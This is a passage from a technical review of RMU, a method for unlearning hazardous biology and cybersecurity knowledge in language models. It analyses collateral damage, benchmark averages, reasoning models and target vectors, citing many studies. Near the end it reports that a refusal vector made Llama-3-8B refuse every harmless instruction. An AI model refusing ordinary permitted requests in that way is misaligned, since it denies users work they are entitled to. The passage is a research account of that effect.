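None of these three studies tested RMU, which, unlike the methods they tested, does not train the model's outputs. The results on law and the RippleBench curves make a similar pattern likely for RMU, but they measure closeness by subject or meaning. How RMU's damage varies with closeness in activations has not been tested.

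### Does entanglement cause the damage?

The studies above show that nearby knowledge suffers more, but not that shared internal features are the cause. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether they are in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, varying how strongly training separated biology from everything else.

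To separate the representations of biology and other subjects, the researchers reserved a small part of each layer for biology and let training on biology articles change only that part. They switched it off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. They trained six models, using this method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Measurements of the final activations confirmed that the representations were more distinct in models that had more of this training.

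Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology with three methods: RMU, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and a method that pushes the weights away from their original values. They compared the harm to other knowledge after the same amount of forgetting, a 0.4 increase in the loss on biology text.

RMU and gradient ascent harmed performance on unrelated text about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. For the third method, the ratio was about 1.3. RMU did the least harm of the three, about a hundredth as much as the third method. The one exception to RMU's trend was the model with 20% of the special training, which was harmed about as little as the most separated models.

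This is good evidence that entanglement contributes to collateral forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training might also have changed other properties of the models, but neither the data nor the unlearning method can explain the difference.

The results for adjacent subjects are less clear. The researchers tested the models on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, which none of the unlearning methods had trained on. With the other two methods, the more separated models again degraded less. With RMU, the results for the six models largely overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's effects were too small to show an order among the models, and do not conclude that entanglement made no difference.

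Two differences may explain why RMU had a small effect on adjacent text here but a severe effect on virology. First, the unlearning here was mild. A 0.4 increase in loss means that the model gave the correct next token about two-thirds of its former probability, on average, whereas Li and colleagues' models produced gibberish on hazardous prompts. Second, the adjacent subjects were broad. Most articles about medicine or the environment are probably further from the forget set than virology is from WMDP.

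### Whether losing introductory virology is a fault

Li and colleagues treat the lost virology and security knowledge as a defect and say that RMU "unlearns too much". But some of this knowledge is arguably part of the hazard, since a person who wanted to misuse virology would have to learn the basics first. WMDP itself has 228 questions on dual-use virology and 271 on background knowledge in cybersecurity. A model that failed all of these but still did well in MMLU virology might not have unlearned very thoroughly.

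Some loss may also be unavoidable if, as Barez and colleagues argued, a model can combine harmless facts in harmful ways. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish this from incidental loss, where a method suppresses two ideas together only because they often appear in the same texts. Dolgova and Stich's definition of collateral loss excludes any loss that retraining would also cause.

These points could justify part of the loss, but probably not all of it. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B fell to chance in virology. That would be the right result only if almost everything the test covers were hazardous, including the epidemiology that public health workers use. Li and colleagues' own scheme also classes basic facts as knowledge to keep.

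The experiment with law is further evidence against the objection. Jurisprudence is not dangerous, yet the model lost most of its knowledge of it when RMU removed other legal subjects. The damage depends on how closely a subject resembles the forget set, whether or not the subject is hazardous. A developer might still choose to remove all virology from a public chatbot, but that choice would not show that RMU can remove only the dangerous part.

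Li and colleagues warn that unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. Their example is detecting unusual network activity. An attacker could use knowledge of how this works to blend in with normal traffic, but a power grid operator needs the same knowledge to notice the attack.

The WMDP paper suggests that hazardous knowledge should be easier to separate from useful knowledge in biology than in computer security, because some hazardous biology knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little use in medicine or defence. It therefore expects WMDP's biology questions to be the better guide for unlearning. The scores do not show a cleaner separation in biology. All three models lost a larger share of their above-chance accuracy in virology than in computer security.

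### An unrestricted model for approved users

To limit this harm, Li and colleagues suggest that approved users, such as security professionals, virologists and people who test models for dangerous behaviour, could use the original model under strict rules while the public uses the unlearned one. They call this structured access and cite OpenAI, which had given some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

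Structured access would make RMU's lack of precision less harmful. A virologist could use the original model, so they would not need the public one to distinguish vaccine research from weapons research. But the developer would have to verify each applicant's identity and intentions, a problem banks call "know your customer". Li and colleagues say developers must solve this problem for structured access to work, but they do not specify who should qualify.

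The proposal also helps experts more than beginners. The MMLU results show losses in introductory knowledge, which a working virologist already has. The people most likely to ask a chatbot such questions include students, nurses and small-business owners trying to secure their computers. Few of them would have a reason to apply for special access or the credentials to get it, so they would use the version that had lost this knowledge.

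## Why average benchmark scores stay high

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, even though the model lost half of its above-chance accuracy in computer security and nearly all of it in virology. One explanation is that RMU disturbs the model mainly when a prompt contains specialised terms, which are rare in general tests. This accounts for much of the pattern, but it does not show that the model's general capability is intact, and other factors may also keep the score high.

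### The argument step by step

The explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. RMU disturbs a model's activations on text marked by specialised terms that are common in the forget set.
2. General benchmarks such as MMLU contain little text of that kind.
3. An average falls only in proportion to the share of questions affected and the size of the loss on them.
4. The average therefore hardly moves.

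A high average score does not necessarily mean that general capability is intact. Li and colleagues conclude that RMU does not significantly compromise general performance, but they also report losses in virology and computer security.

In tests by Huu-Tien and colleagues, adding a single forget token to MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of RMU-treated models by 9.5 to 31 points, which is good evidence for the first premise. The third premise follows from arithmetic.

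The second premise is harder to check because Li and colleagues did not count the MMLU questions that contain forget tokens. It is also not obviously true. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) classes ten of MMLU's 57 subjects as biology, including anatomy, nutrition and professional medicine. All ten presumably share some vocabulary with the biomedical papers in the forget set.

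However, the forget-token tests also give the second premise some indirect support. Mistral-7B scored 58.2% on ordinary MMLU questions after RMU, but 27.2% when the questions contained "SARS-CoV-2". If many ordinary questions already contained terms that disruptive, the first score would have been low too. The disruptive terms must therefore be a narrower group than medical vocabulary in general, at least in the models that kept their MMLU scores.

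### The arithmetic for Zephyr-7B

The fall in an average, D, is the weighted sum of the falls in its parts:

D = Σ wᵢ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the fall in subject i, in percentage points, and wᵢ is that subject's weight in the average.

MMLU has 14,042 test questions, of which 166 are on virology and 100 on computer security. After RMU, Zephyr-7B answered 44 fewer virology questions and 20 fewer computer security questions correctly. Those 64 lost answers lowered its overall score by 0.46 percentage points. The overall score fell by one point, or about 140 answers, so these two subjects account for nearly half of the drop, although they make up less than 2% of the test.

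This calculation gives every question the same weight. An average can also give every subject the same weight, which makes small subjects count for more. The losses of 26.5 and 20 points then lower the average by 46.5/57 = 0.82 points. Li and colleagues ran their tests with version 0.4.2 of lm-evaluation-harness but don't state which average they report. The table therefore gives both, in percentage points.

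| Model | Fall in MMLU | Due to the two subjects, questions weighted equally | Due to the two subjects, subjects weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Yi-34B | 2.0 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Zephyr-7B's scores on the other 55 subjects fell only slightly, by an average of 0.2 points if subjects are weighted equally and 0.6 points if questions are. The terminology explanation predicts this pattern of large losses in two small subjects and almost none elsewhere.

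The virology and security questions could not have lowered the average much further. Even if RMU had left Zephyr-7B guessing at all of them, the average would have fallen by only 0.6 points with questions weighted equally, or 1.2 with subjects weighted equally.

### Why a steady average does not show intact capability

MMLU's weights come from the exams its makers collected, and few users ask questions in those proportions. If half of a hospital laboratory's questions to the model were about virology, and were about as hard as MMLU's, the loss in that subject alone would lower the laboratory's average by 13 points. For someone who never asks about viruses or computer security, the one-point fall in the MMLU average would overstate the damage.

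An average also shows only the net change. Zephyr-7B's score would fall by the same one point whether it lost 140 correct answers and gained none or lost 500 and gained 360. Answers do change in both directions, since Mixtral answered three more college computer science questions correctly after RMU than before. The published averages do not include the number of individual answers that changed, which would show how much the model had altered.

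More seriously, the argument's own premises weaken the score as evidence. If RMU's damage appears mainly when a prompt contains certain terms, and MMLU rarely contains them, then MMLU mostly misses the damage. The score would be high whether RMU had harmed only virology or every task that mentions a virus, such as summarising a patient's notes or working out staff rotas during an outbreak. The forget-token tests suggest that the broader harm is real, because the altered questions required no virology.

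A steady average MMLU score still rules out broad damage to the model's ability to pick the right answer to ordinarily worded questions, the kind of damage older methods caused. A developer can reasonably conclude that RMU preserved most of what MMLU measures, but not that the model kept most of its abilities overall.

### The retain loss as a rival explanation

The retain loss could keep the average score high whatever words the forget set contains. It penalises any drift in the model's activations on Wikipedia articles, and Li and colleagues gave it 1,200 times the weight of the forget loss for Zephyr-7B. MMLU covers many of the same subjects as an encyclopedia. If its questions produce activations similar to those on Wikipedia text, the retain loss would also limit drift on them.

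The three published models are slight evidence that a higher retain weight helps preserve benchmark scores. Yi-34B had the lowest retain weight, at 350, and lost the most on MMLU. But its target vector was also much longer than Zephyr-7B's, and RMU altered different layers in the two models.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because the retain loss pushes the model to distinguish the text to be forgotten from the text to be retained, by their vocabulary or otherwise. They predict different results for a target written in ordinary language. If distinctive vocabulary keeps the average high, removing such a target should lower the average, because the words that trigger the disturbance would appear in every subject. If a heavy retain loss is enough by itself, the average should stay high.

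The choice of settings may also have helped, because Li and colleagues searched for ones that kept MMLU scores high. For each model, they tried every layer from the third to the last and runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates. Such a search doesn't protect abilities that MMLU doesn't measure.

### Removing economics, law and physics

Li and colleagues' experiments with school and university subjects are a first test of the two explanations. Many technical terms in economics and law are also everyday words, such as "demand", "price", "party" and "consideration", as are "work", "force" and "energy" in physics. The researchers removed most equations and exercises from the textbooks, so even the physics text was mainly prose.

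Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell by 1.5 to 4.1 points in these trials. Part of that fall was intended, because MMLU includes the subjects that RMU was removing. The last two columns of the table show the estimated average fall in all subjects except the target and the related subjects that Li and colleagues tested separately. The first row shows the main experiment for comparison, leaving out virology and computer security.

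| Knowledge removed | MMLU before | MMLU after | Fall elsewhere, subjects weighted equally | Fall elsewhere, questions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 58.1 | 57.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Physics | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Economics | 58.6 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Law | 58.6 | 54.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Unlearning economics gives the clearest result. Scores on subjects not closely related to it fell by more than two points on average, several times the drop in the main experiment. This fits the terminology explanation, because words such as "price" and "market" appear throughout MMLU.

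The result for law depends on how the average is weighted. Professional law has 1,534 questions, 11% of the test, so if every question counts equally, the intended loss of law knowledge could account for most of the 4.1-point fall. Physics lies in between, but Zephyr-7B scored only 13.8 points above chance in physics before unlearning, so RMU had less to remove.

The law trial also shows how little a severe loss in one subject affects the average. Accuracy in jurisprudence fell by 34.3 points, but MMLU has only 108 jurisprudence questions, so the model gave 37 fewer correct answers, which lowered the overall score by 0.26 points. Even if all subjects were weighted equally, the loss would lower the average by only 0.6 points.

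Average accuracy fell sharply when several subjects were removed at once. When Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to remove economics, law and physics together, accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell by 19.5 points. This was more than three times the sum of the drops on non-target subjects in the separate trials. Adaptive RMU also sets the length of the target vector differently, so the number of subjects removed may not be the only cause.

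### Removing biology with encyclopedia articles

Doshi and Cooper Stickland applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, comparing a technical forget set with a more ordinary one. For the technical version, they followed the original method, with the WMDP forget sets and Wikitext as the retain set. For the ordinary version, they took the forget set from Wikipedia articles in biology categories and their subcategories, four levels deep, and the retain set from Wikipedia articles on history, philosophy and concepts in physics.

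Both halves of the biology data came from the same encyclopedia, so they shared a style and layout, and RMU could distinguish them mainly by vocabulary and subject. The biology half also contained articles with little biology, such as biographies of biologists, which the researchers kept to test unlearning on imperfect data. Training on these articles with RMU would disturb the model's activations on sentences about birthplaces and careers that could appear in any biography.

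The Wikipedia version did more general harm. It lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the 47 MMLU subjects outside biology from 64.1% to 54.6%, a loss of about a quarter of the model's above-chance accuracy. None of this loss is intended forgetting, since the ten biology subjects are excluded.

Doshi and Cooper Stickland also measured perplexity on ordinary web pages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so higher perplexity means worse prediction.

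| Model | Untreated | RMU with WMDP forget sets | RMU with Wikipedia biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.90 | 8.49 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.6 | 16.5 | 38.6 |

With the technical forget sets, perplexity rose by 7% in Zephyr-7B and 21% in Llama-3-8B. With Wikipedia biology, it rose by 30% in Zephyr-7B and nearly tripled in Llama-3-8B. Wikipedia biology caused the larger rise in both models, which fits the terminology explanation.

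But the target was also broader, covering all of biology rather than material close to weapons work, and the runs differed in how carefully they were tuned. Doshi and Cooper Stickland used Li and colleagues' released model for Zephyr-7B with the WMDP forget sets. For every other combination, they made about ten runs and accepted a version that scored below 20% on the target, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. A model could lose a good deal of general ability and still pass. They also found that results varied considerably between versions saved at different points in the same run.

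Llama-3-8B's results on the technical target suggest that these differences matter. Its MMLU and MT-Bench scores both dropped by more than 5%, although it had the same forget and retain sets as Zephyr-7B, the only RMU model in the study that avoided such a drop. Vocabulary cannot explain the difference, because both models were trained on the same text. The architecture does not make a large loss inevitable either, since Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU lowered the MMLU score of a version of Llama-3-8B by only 1.3 points at layer 6.

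The scoring method may also have affected the comparison. The software that Li and colleagues used records an answer to every question, whereas Doshi and Cooper Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong. In their test of Wikipedia biology, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B answered only about a quarter of the questions. A forced choice between letters cannot detect this failure, so it may produce a higher score than a user's experience would justify.

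### Arithmetic and Korean

An experiment with a small purpose-built model is harder to reconcile with the retain-loss explanation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and arithmetic, then used RMU to make it forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The arithmetic included equations and short word problems about everyday objects, so the operations to forget and those to keep shared their digits and most of their words, with hardly any specialised terms to distinguish them.

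RMU lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 6.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 61.5%. The second drop occurred even though addition and subtraction were the retain set, so the retain loss, with a weight of 200, acted on them directly. In the main WMDP experiments, the retain loss could protect MMLU only indirectly.

Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues tried eight rates. The lowest kept 75.8% accuracy on addition and subtraction but left 22.8% on multiplication and division, and a slightly higher rate than the one they chose gave 52.0% and 3.5%. Another method, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on forget text, kept 79.5% and left 1.3%. The two skills could therefore be separated more fully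 in this model than RMU separated them.

Lee and colleagues ran a second test that is hard to reconcile with the terminology explanation. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then used RMU to remove the Korean. The two languages have different scripts and almost no tokens in common, so a model should easily distinguish the forget set from the retain set. They set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, as in the original Zephyr-7B run.

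The model still got worse at predicting English text. At the lowest of eight learning rates, its loss on English rose from 4.94 to 5.46, so it gave the correct next token about 59% of its former probability, on average. At the highest rate, the loss reached 9.85. The method that evens out probabilities never raised the loss above 4.99.

Distinctive vocabulary and a heavily weighted retain loss were not enough to keep RMU from harming the model's performance on other text, most likely because the settings suited the model poorly. Its activations have 320 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in Zephyr-7B, and RMU adjusted seven of its 14 layers, compared with three of 32 in Zephyr-7B. Tests on such small models may also overstate the harm to larger ones.

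### Novels and song lyrics

Novels are mostly ordinary prose with a few distinctive names. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tested RMU on MUSE-Books, a benchmark in which a model has to forget the Harry Potter books. After RMU, the model scored only 14.9 on questions about related knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 49.6 after their own method, PRISM, and 46.4 after a variant of RMU with extra training against disturbances.

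Yan and colleagues call this a severe collapse and attribute it to the random disturbance of the model's activations. Other methods scored higher, so forgetting the books did not require so large a loss. But the questions covered knowledge related to the target, so the result resembles the drop in virology more than a drop in MMLU. The RMU variant's score also suggests that changes to training can matter as much as the language of the target.

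Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested general capability directly in a larger study, *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. They considered how a developer should respond when asked to stop a model reproducing particular songs or books. They built several forget sets for the same request of about 50 works. One contained extracts from the works, and the others contained extracts from documents that a search had matched to them. These documents came either from web pages on the arts, history and religion or from a mixed collection that also included computer code and worked reasoning.

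The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on six general tests before and after RMU. For each of these forget sets, RMU made at least 94% of the requested passages hard to reproduce.

| Test | Before | Works themselves | Matching web pages | Matching mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 50.6 | 39.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 64.6 | 34.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | 49.1 | 25.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
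| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 76.3 | 47.8 | 14.1 | 7.5 |
| Common sense, two choices (WinoGrande) | 74.4 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 31.7 | 32.9 | 31.1 | 7.3 |

The average score fell by 15.6 points when the forget text came from the works themselves, 38.5 when it came from the web pages and 45.5 when it came from the mixed documents. Ordinary-language targets can therefore greatly lower a model's general scores, as the terminology explanation predicts. The amount of forget text does not explain the ranking, because the works supplied 8,513 extracts and the web pages only 2,901. Documents found by search are more varied than the works, so they probably resemble more of the general tests' content.

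The programming scores show the same pattern. They barely changed when the forget set was songs and books or when it was web pages, but fell by 24 points when it was the collection that included code. The damage seems to depend on the kind of text in the forget set, although Jha and colleagues did not test this separately.

The measured damage also depended heavily on the test. After RMU with the web pages, the model scored zero on mixed reasoning but 67.6% on WinoGrande. A developer who relied on WinoGrande and the programming test would have concluded that the model was nearly unharmed. On WinoGrande and MMLU, a model chooses between given answers, whereas on the tests with the largest losses it generally has to write one.

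However, these results don't refute the retain-loss explanation. Jha and colleagues gave the forget and retain losses equal weight, so the retain loss protected the model much less than it protected Zephyr-7B. They also used the same layer and target length for all their models. Two other models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, forgot much less with every forget set. Olmo still lost 14.6 points on average with the mixed documents, although RMU made only 13% of the requested passages hard to reproduce. RMU can damage general capability without successful forgetting, which is a sign that its settings fit the model poorly.

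### How far the terminology explanation survives

None of these studies changed only the vocabulary of the target. The table compares the four cases in which the retain weight is known.

| Removed | Vocabulary shared with the retain set | Retain weight α | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | Some | 1,200 | MMLU down 1.0 point |
| Korean, 100-million-parameter model | Almost none | 1,200 | English loss up by at least 0.5 |
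| Multiplication and division, 300-million-parameter model | Most | 200 | Addition and subtraction down 26 points |
| Songs and books, Llama-3.1-8B | Much | 1 | Six-test average down 15.6 to 45.5 points |

The vocabulary, the weight, the model, the breadth of the target and the care taken in tuning all changed together in the last two cases. The weights are also hard to compare between models.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the usual WMDP forget and retain texts differ in so many ways that an unlearning method can satisfy both training losses without learning the intended distinction. They found this problem mainly in methods other than RMU. But if RMU also relies on such differences, its high MMLU score may depend partly on the contrast between research papers and encyclopedia articles. That contrast was much smaller in the Wikipedia biology trial, where general capability fell more.

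Terminology is still the best explanation for where the losses fall within MMLU. If the retain loss protected everything equally, we would not expect virology to drop 26 points while most other subjects barely changed, or scores to fall sharply when someone adds a virus's name to an anatomy question. The larger losses with economics, encyclopedia biology and song lyrics also fit this explanation, although each has other possible causes.

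This only partly explains why the average stays high. The Korean trial shows that a distinctive vocabulary is not enough, and the arithmetic trial shows that a retain loss aimed at a skill may fail to protect it. Zephyr-7B's score probably stayed high because the target was narrow, its terms were rare in ordinary text, the retain loss was heavily weighted, and Li and colleagues had chosen the settings partly for their effect on MMLU. The same conditions may not hold for another model or subject.

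## Effects on fluency, reasoning and behaviour

A model can keep a high MMLU score and still write worse, fail at multi-step problems, or respond differently to ordinary requests. Detecting such changes after RMU requires tests in which the model writes its own answers.

### Everyday conversation

Li and colleagues checked fluency with MT-Bench, in which another language model grades replies to everyday tasks. RMU lowered the score from 7.33 to 7.10 for Zephyr-7B, from 7.65 to 7.59 for Yi-34B and from 8.30 to 8.17 for Mixtral-8x7B. The older method LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 1.00, the lowest possible, and SSD lowered it to 5.48. Li and colleagues conclude that RMU roughly maintains conversational ability, but see the drop in Zephyr-7B's score as a sign that unlearning methods need more work.

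These drops may be noise. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), which compares RMU with another method, ran MT-Bench five times on each model and reports a variance of 0.13 between runs. That implies a standard deviation of 0.36, which is larger than any of the three drops. Even if 0.13 is actually the standard deviation, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.18 by chance. However, all three models scored lower after RMU, so a slight real loss is possible.

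The average also can't show whether a loss is spread across many replies or concentrated in a few. MT-Bench gives 160 grades, two for each of its 80 tasks. Zephyr-7B's average would fall by about 0.23 if 37 replies each became one point worse, or if four perfect replies turned into gibberish and the other 156 stayed the same.

Suppose a share p of prompts makes the model write gibberish, which earns a grade of 1, and its replies to all other prompts keep their usual average grade S. The overall average then falls by:

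D = p · (S − 1)

If S = 7.33 and one prompt in a thousand triggers the failure, the average score falls by 0.006, too little to notice. In a hospital laboratory where one prompt in five triggers it, the average falls by 1.27. MT-Bench includes so few science tasks that its score gives almost no indication of how the model would perform in that laboratory.

### Gibberish and refusal

Testing the forget topic separately from other topics shows a difference that an average hides. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, used GPT-2, a much older language model, to measure the perplexity of answers from the original Yi-34B and an RMU version. The two models' answers were easy to tell apart on WMDP questions but differed only subtly on MMLU questions.

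*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduced a method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) and measured fluency on the removed topics. It used reverse perplexity, which is high when a second model assigns the generated text a low probability. In tests on several models, those treated with RMU wrote less fluently than those treated with ELM. ELM also brought WMDP scores close to chance, so a model can fail hazardous questions without producing gibberish.

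For a user, gibberish is usually worse than a refusal. If a nurse asks how long a patient with influenza stays infectious and the model refuses, the nurse knows that the topic is the problem and that they should look elsewhere. Gibberish looks like a fault in the service, so the nurse may try again several times or stop trusting the model's other answers. Gibberish is at least safer than a fluent mistake because no reader would act on it, but a program that passes the model's output straight to another program might not detect it.

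Unlike a refusal, RMU may also affect the rest of the conversation, because the disturbance can continue on every later token. A chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so a virus's name in the first message could spoil an unrelated answer later. MT-Bench would be unlikely to detect this, because its conversations have only two turns and few are likely to mention a virus.

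On multiple-choice questions, a model treated with RMU can fail by favouring one letter. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), RMU made Google's small model gemma-2b-it answer far fewer WMDP biology questions correctly, with no effect on unrelated MMLU questions. The treated model chose option A 62% of the time, up from 25%. This fits the theory that RMU makes a model respond in the same way to all hazardous questions, although a model that did so completely would have chosen the same letter every time.

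### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. One wrong step can make all the later ones wrong, so a disturbance too small to change a one-letter answer might still make a long solution fail.

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen-based model with 14 billion, both of which had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. Besides MMLU, they used three harder tests: AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school mathematics competition), MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 four-choice science questions at graduate level).

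The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. R²MU is the researchers' own variant of RMU.

| Model | Method | WMDP | MMLU | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | none | 61.8 | 53.0 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama, 8B | RMU | 30.7 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama, 8B | R²MU | 30.9 | 46.4 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, 14B | none | 75.7 | 73.4 | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 |
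| Qwen, 14B | RMU | 30.6 | 68.2 | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, 14B | R²MU | 30.7 | 68.4 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 |

RMU clearly damaged the 14B model's reasoning. Its MATH-500 score fell by 21 points, or about 105 problems, which is far too many to be chance. Its scores also fell on AIME (by six problems) and GPQA Diamond (by 19 questions), though these falls would be weak evidence alone.

The 8B model's results give little support to Wang and colleagues' claim that RMU significantly degrades reasoning. After RMU, the model solved as many MATH-500 problems as before, about two fewer AIME problems and about six fewer GPQA Diamond questions. Its clearest loss was on MMLU, where its above-chance accuracy fell by a quarter. Of the two models, the one that lost more on MMLU kept more of its mathematical ability, so MMLU was a poor guide to reasoning.

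Wang and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran RMU on a different forget set, STAR-1, which has about a thousand safety-related prompts with reasoning traces. The 14B model's MATH-500 score fell to 72.2%, while the 8B model's stayed at 85.4%. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the biology and cybersecurity text. It could come from the model's size, its Qwen base or the settings, but comparing two models isn't enough to tell which.

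### What happened to the reasoning traces

RMU suppressed correct final answers more reliably than it removed useful reasoning. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini judge whether each reasoning trace for a WMDP question was irrelevant or contained something useful, such as related facts, grounds for ruling out a wrong option, or support for the right one. RMU reduced the share of traces with useful content from 72.5% to 19.7% in the 8B model and from 86.5% to 31.2% in the 14B model. Final-answer accuracy was within six points of chance.

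This measure is rough, because the judge found nothing useful in 27.5% of the untreated 8B model's traces, although it is unclear how many of those led to a correct answer. But the traces that are still useful after RMU suggest that the method, which trains on research papers and code, only partly carries over to a model's own style of reasoning. Two simpler remedies, making the model skip its reasoning and penalising words such as "wait" that often introduce a second thought, barely changed the shares.

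R²MU adds two terms to RMU's loss:

L = L_RMU + a·U + b·K

U pushes the model's activations on reasoning traces about the forget text towards the target vector. The researchers obtained these traces by cutting each forget passage into segments and having the model reason about each one. K works like the retain loss, but uses worked solutions to mathematics problems instead of Wikipedia articles. The weights a and b set the strength of each term.

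With both terms, useful content remained in 1.0% of the 8B model's traces and none of the 14B model's, and reasoning scores returned almost to their original level. MMLU scores were barely higher than RMU's, so the extra term protects reasoning but not general knowledge.

Without K, U lowered the 8B model's scores on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond to zero. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA Diamond, so the model can't have been giving usable answers. Yet it scored 45.6% on MMLU, within half a point of ordinary RMU. The likely reason is that reasoning traces about viruses share most of their phrasing with those about other subjects, so the model learned to disturb its activations whenever it began to reason.

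This also suggests why ordinary RMU harmed the 14B model. Wikipedia articles contain few long chains of reasoning, so the retain loss does little to preserve reasoning. The recovery with K supports this explanation, although K trains on mathematics and two of the three tests are mathematical. Scores on GPQA Diamond also recovered, so the benefit extends at least to science questions.

### Traits that follow the target vector

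RMU normally pushes activations in a random direction, but a developer could choose one that has meaning inside the model. Huu-Tien and colleagues tested whether using such a direction changes the model's behaviour as well as removing knowledge. To find a direction for truthfulness, they trained a simple classifier to separate the model's activations on true answers from those on false ones, and used the classifier's weights as the direction.

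They measured the effect with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows their results for RMU itself. The open-ended column averages four measures of how closely the model's wording matches reference answers, and the other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Target vector | TruthfulQA, one right option | TruthfulQA, several right options | TruthfulQA, open-ended | MMLU | WMDP |
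|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | untreated | 39.0 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | random | 37.4 | 55.1 | 45.3 | 55.3 | 26.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | truthfulness | 39.5 | 56.1 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 24.9 |
| Mistral-7B | untreated | 28.2 | 42.6 | 38.9 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B | random | 29.8 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 57.4 | 26.6 |
| Mistral-7B | truthfulness | 31.2 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 53.6 | 25.5 |

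With its usual random vector, RMU barely changed truthfulness. When Huu-Tien and colleagues used a truthfulness vector instead, the effect was small in Zephyr-7B and could be chance, but it was larger in Mistral-7B, where the open-ended score rose by 7.1 points. The truthfulness vector also lowered MMLU scores more than the random vector did, by 1.5 points in Zephyr-7B and 3.8 in Mistral-7B. They built the vector from half of the open-ended questions and tested on the other half, but the multiple-choice versions may include questions used to build it.

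Few TruthfulQA questions concern weapons or hacking, so any change in the answers means that RMU also shifts activations on ordinary text, despite the retain loss. A small shift in a random direction may have little effect on later layers, whereas a shift of the same size in a meaningful direction can change the answer.

The effects were larger in Huu-Tien and colleagues' variant of RMU, which adds the vector to the original activation. Adding a truthfulness vector raised the open-ended scores by 5.4 points in Zephyr-7B and 12.8 in Mistral-7B. A refusal vector raised the share of harmless instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 3.8% to 100%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so someone who checked only MMLU would have seen little sign of damage. Other vectors made models label negative film reviews as positive or continue English sentences in French.

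A random vector could have such effects by accident if it happened to point along a meaningful direction. Huu-Tien and colleagues show that this is unlikely. For a random unit vector u and a unit vector v that stands for some trait, in d dimensions, the probability that their cosine similarity lies between −ε and ε is at least:

1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)·ε²/2)

In Zephyr-7B, d is 4,096, so the similarity is below 0.05 with at least 98.8% probability. The proof assumes every direction is equally likely, which isn't true of RMU because its vector has no negative entries. But the measured similarity of random vectors to the directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal was also close to zero.

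A random vector can change a model's behaviour even if it matches no trait. In one test of the variant, Mistral-7B with a random vector failed to answer "positive" or "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews, while the untreated model never failed this way. Another random-vector version failed this way on only 0.5% of negative reviews. Huu-Tien and colleagues generally describe the effects of random vectors as marginal, but this case suggests that similar training runs can produce models that behave very differently.

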